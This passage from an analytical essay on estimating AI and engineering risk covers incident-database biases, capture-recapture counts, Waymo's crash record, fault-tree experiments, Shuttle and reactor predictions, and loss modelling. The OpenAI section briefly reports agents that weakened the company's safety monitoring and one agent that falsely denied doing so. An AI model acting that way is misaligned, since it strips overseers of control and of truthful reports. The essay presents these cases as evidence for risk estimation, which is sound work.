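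These biases can make a tail look heavier or lighter than it is. Suppose the press covered the assistant in the running example. Its five common failure modes each cause 100 incidents a month, but they are no longer newsworthy after the first few stories. A rare mode is new nearly every time it appears, so reporters might cover a much larger share of those incidents, and the record would exaggerate the tail. If editors then filed every incident under "lack of capability", the record would no longer show the tail. The Good–Turing estimate of unseen failures can't correct for these biases because it requires a random sample of use.

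### Estimating the incidents that nobody recorded

Biologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a second catch is marked. The same method, called capture-recapture, can estimate how many incidents are missing from both of two collections.

Suppose collection A lists 60 incidents for a given year, collection B lists 50, and 15 appear in both. B has therefore found a quarter of A's incidents. If B was no more likely to find those than any others, it found a quarter of all incidents, so there were 200. In general,

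total incidents ≈ (number in A × number in B) / number in both.

Together the lists hold 95 different incidents, so about 105 are in neither. This estimate is rough because the lists have only 15 incidents in common. The 95% interval for the total number of incidents runs from about 130 to 260.

The method depends on the two collections being independent. The table shows what happens if B's editors take some of their entries from A.

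| Where B's entries come from | In A | In B | In both | Estimated total | Estimated to be in neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's own searches | 60 | 50 | 15 | 200 | 105 |
| The same searches, plus 15 copied from A | 60 | 65 | 30 | 130 | 35 |
| Only copies from A | 60 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 0 |

Copying increases the overlap between collections without adding new incidents, so it makes them look more complete than they are. The last row describes the MIT tracker and the AIID. Comparing those two would suggest that the AIID had missed nothing.

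The AIID and the OECD's monitor gather their cases separately, but both depend on the press, and this has a similar effect. Suppose that 50 of the 200 incidents were prominent and 150 were obscure, and that each collection independently found 80% of the prominent ones and 10% of the obscure ones. Each would then list about 55 incidents, with 33 or 34 in common, and the formula would give a total of about 90 instead of 200. An analyst who could separate prominent incidents from obscure ones could correct this by applying the formula to each group, but the two lists would share only one or two obscure incidents, so the estimate for that group would be very unreliable.

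Other errors push the estimate up. If an analyst doesn't recognise that two differently worded entries describe the same incident, the overlap between the lists looks too small. Duplicate entries in one list also raise the estimate, because they are counted as extra incidents that the other list missed. For the existing collections, the shared dependence on the press is probably the bigger problem, which would make the result closer to a minimum than a best estimate.

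A better second source would collect incidents in a different way. For example, a hospital's own error reports could show how many of an assistant's dosing mistakes are never reported in the news. But neither source would include mistakes that nobody noticed.

### Waymo's record

Driverless cars have the best incident data of any AI system, because companies know how far their cars have driven and US rules require them to report crashes. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or about 180 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020. The count includes crashes that were the other driver's fault.

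The human figure is less certain than Waymo's. According to a federal estimate, about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate to account for them. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo does not correct the human rate for crashes in which an airbag went off, and still finds 82% fewer of them.

Independent researchers have found a smaller reduction using a different measure. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which counted crashes serious enough to report to the police over about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers across four cities, although its rate was higher in Austin.

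The 82% figure has held steady. Waymo reported the same figure after 170 million miles and again after 220 million (Waymo, 2026). Some of this steadiness is automatic because each total includes the earlier miles. But the totals also imply a reduction of roughly 80% to 85% over the last 51 million miles alone, if the human benchmark stayed about the same.

#### New kinds of failure

Over the same period, Waymo's cars kept failing in ways that made the news. Between May and July 2026, the AIID added incidents in which one robotaxi drove onto light-rail tracks in Phoenix, another got in the way of an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, and a third entered a flooded road in San Antonio and was swept away. Waymo's cars had also failed to stop for school buses, and a school district tried without success to help fix that problem.

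Failures on freeways, where Waymo began carrying passengers in California in November 2025, had the most serious consequences. By the following April, its cars had entered closed construction zones in Arizona and California. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that similar incidents in May led to restrictions and corrective actions, and that Waymo stopped its freeway rides nationwide before gradually bringing them back from late July. It also describes two later 	incidents. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

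California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways starting 11 November, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" (quoted in Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere. Days later it issued two recalls over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). Waymo said the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

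#### How both can be true

The simplest reason is that the two records measure different things. Waymo's comparison covers only injury crashes on surface streets, because the company hasn't yet driven enough freeway miles for a statistical comparison. The three cars near Burlingame were on a freeway and hit nothing, so incidents like theirs wouldn't change the 82% figure, however often they happened. The figure also leaves out harm from a delayed ambulance.

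But the figure would barely change even if the new failures did cause injuries on surface streets. If ten new failure modes had each caused one injury crash, Waymo's total would have risen from about 180 to 190, and the reduction would have fallen from 82% to 81%. Improvements on common kinds of crash affect the figure far more. At intersections, for example, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers.

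A growing fleet will also run into new kinds of failure even if its cars get no worse. Waymo published an early comparison with human drivers at 7.1 million miles. A failure that happens once in 10 million miles had about an even chance of appearing by then. The fleet drove about 51 million miles in three months in spring 2026, and at that pace the same failure would happen about five times a quarter. A failure that happens once in 100 million miles had a 7% chance of appearing in the first 7.1 million miles and a 93% chance of appearing by June 2026.

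The injury count is the stronger evidence for estimating total risk. It includes crashes from every cause, including causes no one had thought of. With about 180 crashes, the 95% interval is roughly 0.58 to 0.78 per million miles, accounting only for chance. The evidence is weaker for the worst outcomes. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, which implies about 3 crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers. The company acknowledges that it has too few miles to show a difference in deaths alone. At the national rate that RAND used, human drivers would have had about three fatal accidents over this distance.

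The count also reflects only past driving in particular places. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) noted that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so today's cars may differ from those that drove many of those miles. Waymo combines data from different software versions because separating them would leave too few crashes to compare.

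A list of failure modes drawn up a year earlier would have missed the new kinds of failure. We would expect new kinds under Koopman's heavy-tail argument, but also whenever a company moves onto freeways and into new cities, where failures can happen that were impossible before. The construction closures are better evidence that a fix can fail than that new kinds of failure keep appearing, since Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. That matters for any forecast that assumes each failure mode disappears after it first appears. Three cars also entered the same closure on the same day, which looks like a common-cause failure.

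### OpenAI's published cases

Records for AI agents are much less complete. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. Four days later, ABC News reports, the company described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of those agents then falsely denied doing so.

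Such cases are useful for listing failure modes because they prove that a kind of failure can happen in practice, but they don't show how often it happens. If OpenAI's agents had carried out 10 million tasks over the period, 19 cases would be a rate of about one in 500,000. If they had carried out a billion, it would be about one in 50 million. Either rate would be a minimum, since there would have been 190 cases if OpenAI had noticed and published only one in ten.

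The dates are just as hard to interpret. A cluster of cases in May and June might mean that the agents behaved worse then, that people used them more, or that OpenAI looked harder at those months. We also can't safely compare OpenAI with a company that has published fewer cases, because that company might have safer agents, fewer users or weaker monitoring, or might disclose less of what it finds. Waymo's record, by contrast, supports a total for injury crashes, but the public learns about many of the individual kinds of failure from videos and regulators instead.

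### What a record would need to support a total

The first requirement is a measure of exposure, or how much the system is used, for each version and type of use. Waymo publishes its miles for each city, which lets others check its rates. An AI developer could publish the number of conversations or agent tasks each month, along with the share that involved medical questions or access to a computer. People who report incidents usually can't supply these figures because they know only about the use that went wrong. Even with a standard form for describing incidents, such as the one with 29 criteria in the OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025), calculating a rate therefore requires usage data from developers.

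The definition of an incident also has to stay the same. Waymo must report any contact that causes or allegedly causes damage, and in 41% of its reported vehicle-to-vehicle and single-vehicle collisions, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour. Human drivers rarely report such bumps to the police, so comparing all reported collisions would make Waymo look far worse than it is. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* notes that discussions in 2024 produced no agreed standard for what counts as a "serious" incident. In November 2024, the OECD changed how it classifies incidents, and it has been relabelling older entries. Without the relabelling, any trend across that date would partly reflect the change in method.

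Near misses provide evidence sooner than accidents do. Suppose cars entered closed lanes once per million freeway miles, and one entry in 200 led to a crash. A fleet would record 100 entries in 100 million miles but would need 20 billion miles to record 100 crashes. An analyst could estimate the crash rate much earlier by counting entries and simulating how often they lead to crashes. A car that fails to recognise a closure may not log entering it, so someone would also have to compare the cars' routes with records of roadworks.

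Finally, the record should give the date and the exposure at which each kind of failure first appeared. Suppose a fleet drives 50 million miles in one quarter and 100 million in the next, and the record shows five new kinds of failure and then ten. Although the quarterly count doubled, new kinds are appearing at a steady rate of one per 10 million miles, which suggests that many more remain. If the second quarter had brought only two, the rate would have fallen to one per 50 million miles, which would suggest that few kinds of failure that rare remained to be found. The record should also give the date of each repair, to separate new kinds of failure from old ones that came back, as the construction closures did.

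## How much do itemised risk estimates leave out or overstate?

An assessor who lists failure modes usually knows the list is incomplete and adds a line for everything else. In experiments from 1978, described in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein tested whether people give that line enough weight.

### Out of sight, out of mind

The three psychologists showed college students a fault tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full tree had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine and mischief, plus one for "all other problems". Students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch. Other students did the same with a tree that lacked three of the six named branches. The psychologists warned all the students that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

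Students with a shorter tree should have added the missing branches' share to "all other problems". The table shows how much they put there, along with the results for professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience. The "should have been" column comes from the answers of people who saw the full tree, so it doesn't depend on how often cars really fail for each reason.

| Who saw the shorter tree | Missing branches | "Other" in the full tree | Should have been | Was |
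|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The two groups of students increased their allowance for missing causes by only 16% and 28% of the amount they should have. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive, but the mechanics made 41% of the needed increase, more than twice the share made by the students who saw the same tree. Even so, the mechanics' final allowance was only half as large as it should have been.

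In a second study, people who saw a shorter tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. An incomplete list can therefore lower someone's estimate of the total as well as distort how they divide it.

Dividing a list more finely has the opposite effect and raises the estimated total. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, reprinted 2012), the original paper on these experiments, reports that people gave a branch more weight when it appeared as two branches. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) explains the effect more generally by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events. Describing an event in more parts raises its judged probability, and describing the alternative in more parts lowers it. Someone who puts the chance of a serious failure at 10% might, if asked separately, give 4% to privacy failures, 5% to medical ones and 6% to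 fraud, which alone add up to 15%.

Tversky and Koehler found that the effect is weaker when people judge frequencies. An assessor may therefore get better answers by asking how many conversations in a million will fail than how likely a failure is. The effect also depends on which parts the description names. Wisniewski and co-authors found that naming an atypical example could lower the judged probability of the whole.

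People are also too sure of their estimates for the items they do list. Slovic and colleagues summarise experiments in which people gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time, but 20% to 50% of the true values fell outside them. In another study, seven internationally known engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed it.

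Ranges that are too narrow make a total too low, because the mean of an uncertain rate depends on how high the rate might be. Suppose an analyst gives a rare failure an error factor (the 95th percentile divided by the median) of 10, but 20% of true values fall outside ranges that should hold 98% of them. If the failure rate follows a lognormal distribution, the error factor should have been about 65, which makes the mean 25 times the median instead of 2.7 times.

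### What happened to rockets and reactors

Risk predictions for the Space Shuttle show how large these errors can be. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, a NASA-funded paper by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, compares them with a later reconstruction. Unknown risks are those nobody has identified, and underappreciated risks are those people have identified but rated too low.

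In 1982, the consultants J. H. Wiggins Co. estimated from engineering judgement that the chance of losing a Space Shuttle crew was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per flight. A year later, another firm relied more on failure data and estimated about 1 in 35. After the *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents, analysts used a fuller model to calculate what the risk had been at each launch. The result for the first flight, in 1981, was 1 in 12. By that standard, the 1982 estimate was 80 to 800 times too low and the 1983 estimate about three times.

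The 1 in 12 figure comes from a model and may be somewhat high. The Shuttle completed its first 24 flights without losing a crew, and at that risk the chance of doing so would have been only 12%. But the 1982 estimate of 1 in 1,000 fits the record even less well, because it implies only a 2.5% chance of losing a crew by the 25th flight, when *Challenger* was lost.

Benjamin and colleagues estimated that a detailed risk assessment just before that flight would have found only about a fifth of the true risk. They attribute both accidents to underappreciated risks. Engineers already knew that O-ring seals could fail in the cold and that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter. Both risks already belonged on the list, so correcting the estimate required giving them higher probabilities rather than adding more items.

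Other rockets also failed more often at first. Among 15 launch systems that flew at least five times between 1957 and 1999, 28% of the first five launches failed, compared with about 7% of all launches. This fourfold difference doesn't directly measure what a risk assessment would have missed, since most of these programmes never had one and engineers improved the rockets over time.

Nuclear power allows a more direct comparison between prediction and experience. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study predicted one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate.

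With only three accidents, the 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.8 to 12, so chance could explain the gap, though not easily. The study was also about American reactors, and only one of the accidents happened in the United States. Benjamin and colleagues suggest the true ratio when the study appeared was between 4 and 10. They get the 10 by counting only the first 4,000 reactor-years, which included both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and stopping the count soon after two accidents is bound to give a high rate.

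They attribute only Fukushima to a known risk. The Reactor Safety Study left out the poor control-room instruments that contributed to Three Mile Island, and risk analyses did not cover the kind of operator actions that started the Chernobyl accident. Known risks therefore caused one accident in about 15,000 reactor-years, close to the predicted rate. One accident can't establish a rate, but this suggests that omissions caused more of the error than wrong figures for the listed risks, the reverse of what happened with the Shuttle.

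### Allowances for what is missing

Benjamin and colleagues used this history to suggest allowances, adapted from NASA's system safety handbook, for new systems. Each allowance is a multiple of the assessed risk.

| Conditions | Allowance, as a multiple of the listed risk | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| At least 125 flights or other cycles of operation, and the risk has levelled off | 0 | Four launch systems after 125 flights |
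| Little time pressure, safety ahead of cost, no significantly new technology | About 1 | Delta |
| Strong time pressure and new technology, but safety ahead of cost | About 2 | Shuttle, had it flown with later improvements |
| Strong time pressure, new technology, and cost or schedule at least as important as safety | About 4 | Shuttle |
| Extreme time pressure, technology well beyond existing knowledge, safety far behind cost or schedule | Up to 9 | Molniya and Soyuz |

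Suppose a new rocket must have no more than a 1 in 100 chance of failure and needs an allowance of four times the listed risk. The total is then five times the listed risk, so the listed risk can be at most 1 in 500.

The table looks more precise than its evidence allows. Most rows rest mainly on one rocket programme, and Benjamin and colleagues chose the conditions after they knew how each programme had turned out. They say the figures are not meant to be prescriptive and most of their data come from space programmes. They also say the allowances don't apply if the assessment knowingly neglects important sources of risk, so an assessor who has screened out the assistant's 2,000 rare failure modes can't use such an allowance to account for them.

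Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, proposed adding "unknown causes" to the fault tree as an extra branch. The analyst starts with a belief about the system's total failure probability, T, based on the record of similar systems. If the listed causes have a combined probability K, and the unknown causes are independent of them, the unknown causes have probability

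(T − K) / (1 − K).

For example, launch vehicles' failure rates have historically levelled off at around 1 in 200. If the listed causes of failure for a new rocket add up to 1 in 1,000, but the analyst expects it to do only as well as its predecessors, the unknown causes have a probability of about 1 in 250. The full method also uses the analysis to revise the estimate of the total, so the analyst has to judge what fraction of the total risk such analyses usually find. Everett and Dezfuli use an average of 30% in their illustration.

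Nuclear regulators treat completeness uncertainty separately from uncertainty about a model's input values and uncertainty about whether the model is right. A draft of the NRC's guidance gives two examples of completeness uncertainty: a phenomenon that nobody has recognised, and a known factor that analysts have no agreed method for including.

The final version of *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) sets out how to screen known gaps for importance. Plant operators can also refine the analysis, change what they are asking permission to do, or add compensating safety measures. Screening can't deal with a phenomenon that nobody has recognised, so the guidance relies partly on monitoring the plant and correcting problems as they appear, which works only if the first sign of a problem is not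 a catastrophe.

### When the calculation may be wrong

Even a complete list can give a misleading total if the reasoning behind it contains a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

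Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then contributes one in a million to the total risk. That is 1,000 times the report's estimate, so the estimate itself hardly affects the total.

Assuming a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also examined a safety argument that put the risk of one kind of particle collider disaster below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%.

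The safety case for that collider turned out to have a gap. It relied partly on Earth's survival of natural collisions of the same kind, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected analysis put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so finding a flaw in a safety argument doesn't always raise the estimated risk.

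Ord and colleagues accept that, for most estimates, a flaw could mean the true figure is higher or lower. But when the calculated probability is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this argument to courts. It mentions a physicist's spoken estimate of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ for the probability of a black-hole disaster at a later collider, but nobody can be nearly that sure of having made no mistake.

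The argument's weak point is the chance of catastrophe if the reasoning is flawed, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest part to estimate. If that chance is 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the example's answer drops to about 2 in a billion. If it is 10%, the answer rises to 1 in 10,000. The formula shows that the report's figure is too low to rely on, but we can't use it to calculate a better one without knowing this chance.

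A second, independent argument can greatly lower the risk estimate. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million, and the estimate in the example falls to about 2 in a billion. But arguments can share flaws, just as machines can share causes of failure. If one flaw in ten affects both arguments, the estimate is about 1 in 10 million.

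The correction to a measured rate is usually negligible. If the assistant's measured failure rate is 15 per million conversations, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the count missed half the failures, the expected rate rises by only 0.1%.

### How a long list inflates the total

The same caution can greatly overstate the total risk when the list is long. Suppose an assessor lists 1,000 ways in which an assistant could cause a catastrophe within a year. There is no data on any of them, and entering zero seems reckless, so the assessor gives each a default probability of 1 in 100,000. The total is then 1 in 100. The table compares this with the correct total if the true probabilities are lower.

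| True probability of each item | True total | Default total is too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million | 10,000 |

The total depends entirely on the length of the list and the default probability assigned to each remote event. Yet each entry looks harmless, and few reviewers would argue over whether that default should be 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. If the assessor splits every item in two and gives each half the same default, the total doubles to 1 in 50 without any new evidence. This can't happen with measured rates, which is why the assistant's 1,500 incidents a month stayed the same however we grouped them.

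The errors don't cancel either, as independent errors largely would, because every row contains the same error. Judging each item separately probably wouldn't help much when the probabilities are very small. Slovic and colleagues asked people which of two causes of death was more common and what odds they would give on being right. People were right 87% of the time at odds of 10,000 to 1, 85% at 100,000 to 1, and 90% at a million to 1 or more. A hundredfold difference in stated odds corresponded to almost no difference in accuracy. The study tested people's confidence in their answers, not their estimates of failure rates, but someone who writes "one in a billion" instead of "one in a million" may likewise be expressing only a stronger feeling that the event won't happen.

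Guesses about rare events also tend to be too high. Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues found in *Judged frequency of lethal events* that people overestimate deaths from rare causes and underestimate deaths from common ones. According to figures in *Facts vs. Fears*, the eight rarest of 41 causes, such as botulism and fireworks, killed a combined 54 Americans a year. People's estimates for the eight add up to 883, about 16 times the true total. They guessed about 24,000 deaths from heart disease, when the true figure was 738,000. Adding up such guesses would therefore give too high a total for a list of only rare causes, but could give too low a total for a list that also includes common ones.

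Overlaps inflate the sum further. "Leaks a password", "reveals private data" and "obeys instructions hidden in an email" could all describe the same incident. If the 1,000 items are 200 different catastrophes, each described five ways, the total should be 1 in 500 even if the default is right. If the default is also ten times too high, the total should be 1 in 5,000, so the list overstates the risk 50-fold.

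A default can also be too low for the few items that contribute most of the risk. If ten of the 1,000 items each have a true probability of 1 in 200, those ten add up to 5%, five times the default total. The assessor's total is then too low, even though the default is too high for almost every item.

The historical record contains fewer clear cases of overstatement, partly because the absence of a disaster is weak evidence that an estimate was too high. One possible case is the Apollo programme, whose risk analysis predicted many astronaut deaths, according to *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering* (Jones, 2019). A fire killed three astronauts during a ground test, but none died on the 11 crewed flights. That doesn't prove the analysis wrong, since even a 10% risk per flight leaves a 31% chance of 11 flights without a loss. Jones writes that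 people believed the prediction but stopped the analysis because it could damage the programme. NASA then relied on qualitative methods until after *Challenger*. A frightening estimate of total risk can lead an organisation to stop calculating it, whether or not the estimate is right.

### Which corrections are defensible?

Before adding anything for missing failures, the assessor should merge overlapping items and replace defaults with an estimate for each group, so that splitting an item no longer changes the total. For the 1,000 remote catastrophes, the assessor would estimate the chance that at least one in a family happens, then divide it among the members if separate figures are needed. Support theory suggests that a judgement of the whole will be lower than the sum of separate judgements, so the assessor should ask different people for each and report the gap. The car experiments suggest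 that people judging the whole should first see a full list, because they may overlook failures they aren't shown.

An assessor should allow for a faulty calculation once, across the whole list. If they instead raise each of 1,000 items from one in a billion to one in a million, the total becomes about 1 in 1,000. If the method has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, that total implies that they expect about one of the listed catastrophes to happen when it is flawed, which may be far more than they believe.

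For ordinary failures, the company can measure how much risk its list misses by comparing the list with a count of failures in real use. If 10 of the 15 failures in a million conversations match nothing on the assistant's list, the unlisted risk is about twice the listed risk, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 7.5 times. That interval is nearly as wide as the range in NASA's whole table, but it comes from data on the assistant itself. With ten times as many conversations and the same proportions, it would narrow to about 1.4 to 2.9 times. The company can use the singleton method to estimate how much of the risk would still be missing after it added the newly found modes to its list.

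Borrowing an allowance from rockets or reactors is harder to justify. NASA's multiples apply to a full assessment whose figures agree with experience of similar systems, and no AI developer has an equivalent. If the list of entries is arbitrary, multiplying its total also magnifies the effect of the list's length. With an allowance of 4, the 1,000 default entries would give a total of 5% a year, and 500 would give 2.5%.

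The other conditions differ too. A rocket does much the same job on every flight, and engineers usually investigate each failure and change the design before many more launches. In the launch records, these changes halved the total risk after about 40 flights. An assistant receives open-ended requests, and its developer may replace the model before anyone has found the cause of a rare failure. An assistant also has no clear equivalent of 125 cycles of operation, since 125 conversations would reveal almost nothing about rare failures, and a developer would go through many versions of the model in 125 months.

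*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with those before the *Challenger* launch, argues that the evidence differs only in degree. The Shuttle's engineers had no large statistical trials either, and rough expert judgement is unavoidable when doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good reason to allow for unlisted catastrophes, but not to choose a multiple of 4 over 1 or 40. The true multiple for AI could be larger than for rockets because the inputs are so varied, or smaller for a system that has already handled billions of closely monitored conversations. A developer who borrows NASA's figures should therefore label them as an assumption and show the listed risk separately.

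## How should the parts be combined and used in a deployment decision?

A developer who has tested the assistant on a million real conversations knows some of its failure modes and can estimate the combined rate of others. There will also be failures that the test could not reveal. Adding the risks from all three groups gives a total for the deployment decision, but the developer should still list them separately, because each is based on different evidence and is reduced in different ways.

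### The assistant's estimate, line by line

| | Incidents a month | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Failure modes seen in the test | 320 | 60 to 880 |
| Modes not yet seen, but within reach of a longer test | 1,180 | 620 to 2,100 |
| Allowance for failures the test could not show | 470 | 200 to 1,170 |
| Total | 1,970 | |

The 320 incidents a month would come from the 13 or so modes found in the test if nobody fixed them. The test alone gives a poor estimate of this number, because the modes that appeared once are used to estimate the risk from unseen modes. That leaves only about three failures, all from modes that appeared more than once, for estimating the risk from the seen modes, and a count of three is compatible with anything from 60 to 880 incidents a month. But the developer now knows what the seen modes look like and can search a month of conversations for them. A reliable search would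 find about 320 incidents, with a margin of error of about 11%.

Nobody can search for the unseen modes, so reducing the margin of error on the estimate of 1,180 requires testing more randomly chosen conversations. A test ten times as long would cut that margin to about 20% either way. It would also move about 230 incidents a month from the unseen line to the seen one, but the total would stay the same until someone fixed the newly found modes.

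The allowance rests on two invented figures. Suppose the developer plants 50 known failures among the test conversations and the graders catch 45. If the graders miss real failures at the same rate, about 170 incidents a month go uncounted, with a range of 50 to 420. They may miss real failures more often, because planted failures are always of a known kind. Suppose also that the assistant is about to gain 10 million conversations a month in languages the test didn't cover. These would add 150 incidents a month at the tested failure rate and 750 at five times that rate. The developer guesses that the rate will be twice the tested one, which would add 300.

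The combined range for the seen and unseen modes should be calculated from the 15 failures in the test, which the two lines together represent, rather than by adding the lower and upper limits of their separate ranges. A count of 15 gives a range of 840 to 2,470 incidents a month. The allowance, which makes up about a quarter of the total, has no such statistical basis, and anyone reading the total should know that this part is mostly judgement.

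### Why severity needs separate totals

So far, every incident has counted as equally harmful. Suppose again that one rare mode does 10,000 times as much harm as the others. The 2,005 tested modes then cause an average of about 6,500 units of harm a month, but the harm in any single month is far from that average. It is about 1,500 units in the six months out of ten when the severe mode doesn't occur, and at least 11,500 in the others.

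Two totals describe this assistant better: about 1,500 ordinary incidents a month and one severe incident every two months. A test of a million conversations measures the ordinary total fairly well. But if the test finds no severe failures, the upper limit on their rate is still 300 a month, 600 times the true rate.

A single weighted sum also permits trades that few people would accept. If a death counts as much as 10,000 minor errors, a company can offset an extra death by preventing 10,000 spelling mistakes. Setting a separate limit for each band of severity prevents such trades.

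#### One loss usually dominates

When severity has a heavy tail, a very large total loss nearly always comes from one event. Suppose the chance that an incident costs more than x million dollars is x^(−1.5), for any x above 1. If two incidents occur, the chance that at least one costs more than a billion dollars is about 1 in 16,000. The chance that both cost more than half a billion is 1 in 125 million, about 8,000 times smaller.

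If the chance instead fell exponentially, by the same factor for every extra million dollars, one loss above a billion would be only twice as likely as two above half a billion. Statisticians call the heavy-tailed pattern the principle of a single big jump. The principle applies to totals far above the usual level, while ordinary years still consist of many small losses.

A count of incidents is therefore a poor measure of catastrophic risk. A wrong drug dose can't grow into a cyberattack, so the count is less informative than it would be if every incident had the same small chance of becoming a disaster. If the assistant's ordinary incidents cost $1,000 each, they add up to $18 million a year, and a billion-dollar catastrophe costs as much as about 55 years of them. A 1% annual chance of that catastrophe, which the incident count doesn't measure, has an expected cost of $10 million a year,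 more than the $9 million a year saved by halving the ordinary incidents.

### Modelling the total loss

Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposed a way to estimate the whole range of possible losses. The analyst breaks a process into stages, gives each stage a probability distribution for its loss, and adds the losses:

total loss = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_n.

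His example is a delivery business with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse, and delivering them. To see what changes when AI-driven robots pick the goods instead of people, the analyst replaces the distribution for that stage and compares the new total with the old one.

The stages can affect one another. Perrier uses a Markov chain to give the probabilities that a component moves between states such as working, partly failed and failed. He uses a function called a copula to describe how quantities such as cost and delay vary together, including whether they tend to be extreme at the same time. A simulation then repeatedly draws a loss for every stage and adds the losses.

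There is seldom enough data on AI failures to fit these distributions, so Perrier borrows "lookalike" distributions from similar processes. An analyst might start with records of conventional warehouse machines and add a small probability ε of an extreme loss drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. As records of the AI system build up, the analyst revises both.

Perrier describes two common ways to summarise the results. Value at risk is the loss that a company has a chosen probability, such as 95%, of not exceeding. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the remaining worst cases. Suppose the assistant costs its operator $18 million in an ordinary year and has a 1% chance of costing $1 billion in a year.

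| Size of the catastrophe | Value at risk, 95% | Expected shortfall, worst 5% of years |
|---|---|---|
| None | $18 million | $18 million |
| $1 billion | $18 million | $214 million |
| $10 billion | $18 million | $2 billion |

Value at risk ignores the catastrophe because it falls outside the 95%. Expected shortfall includes it, but is only as accurate as the 1% estimate of its probability. In Perrier's method, experts choose ε, and data may not correct their choice for a long time, since an event with a true probability of 1% a year has a 74% chance of not happening in 30 years. If the borrowed tail is heavy enough, the expected shortfall is infinite, but the simulation will still output a finite number.

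#### Estimates and guarantees

Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. They found that all five use probabilistic estimates for risk in general but add deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events. One such guarantee is the aviation rule that no single failure may be catastrophic, which applies however unlikely the failure is.

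Touzet and colleagues want the same for AI but acknowledge that developers can't yet give strong guarantees about a neural network whose workings they don't understand. Developers can more easily give guarantees about what surrounds the model. For example, an assistant with no connection to a payment system can't transfer money, whatever goes wrong inside it.

For the probabilistic part, they suggest that developers model their risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with tolerance thresholds set beforehand. They leave the choice of thresholds to policymakers.

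### Pricing disasters that haven't happened

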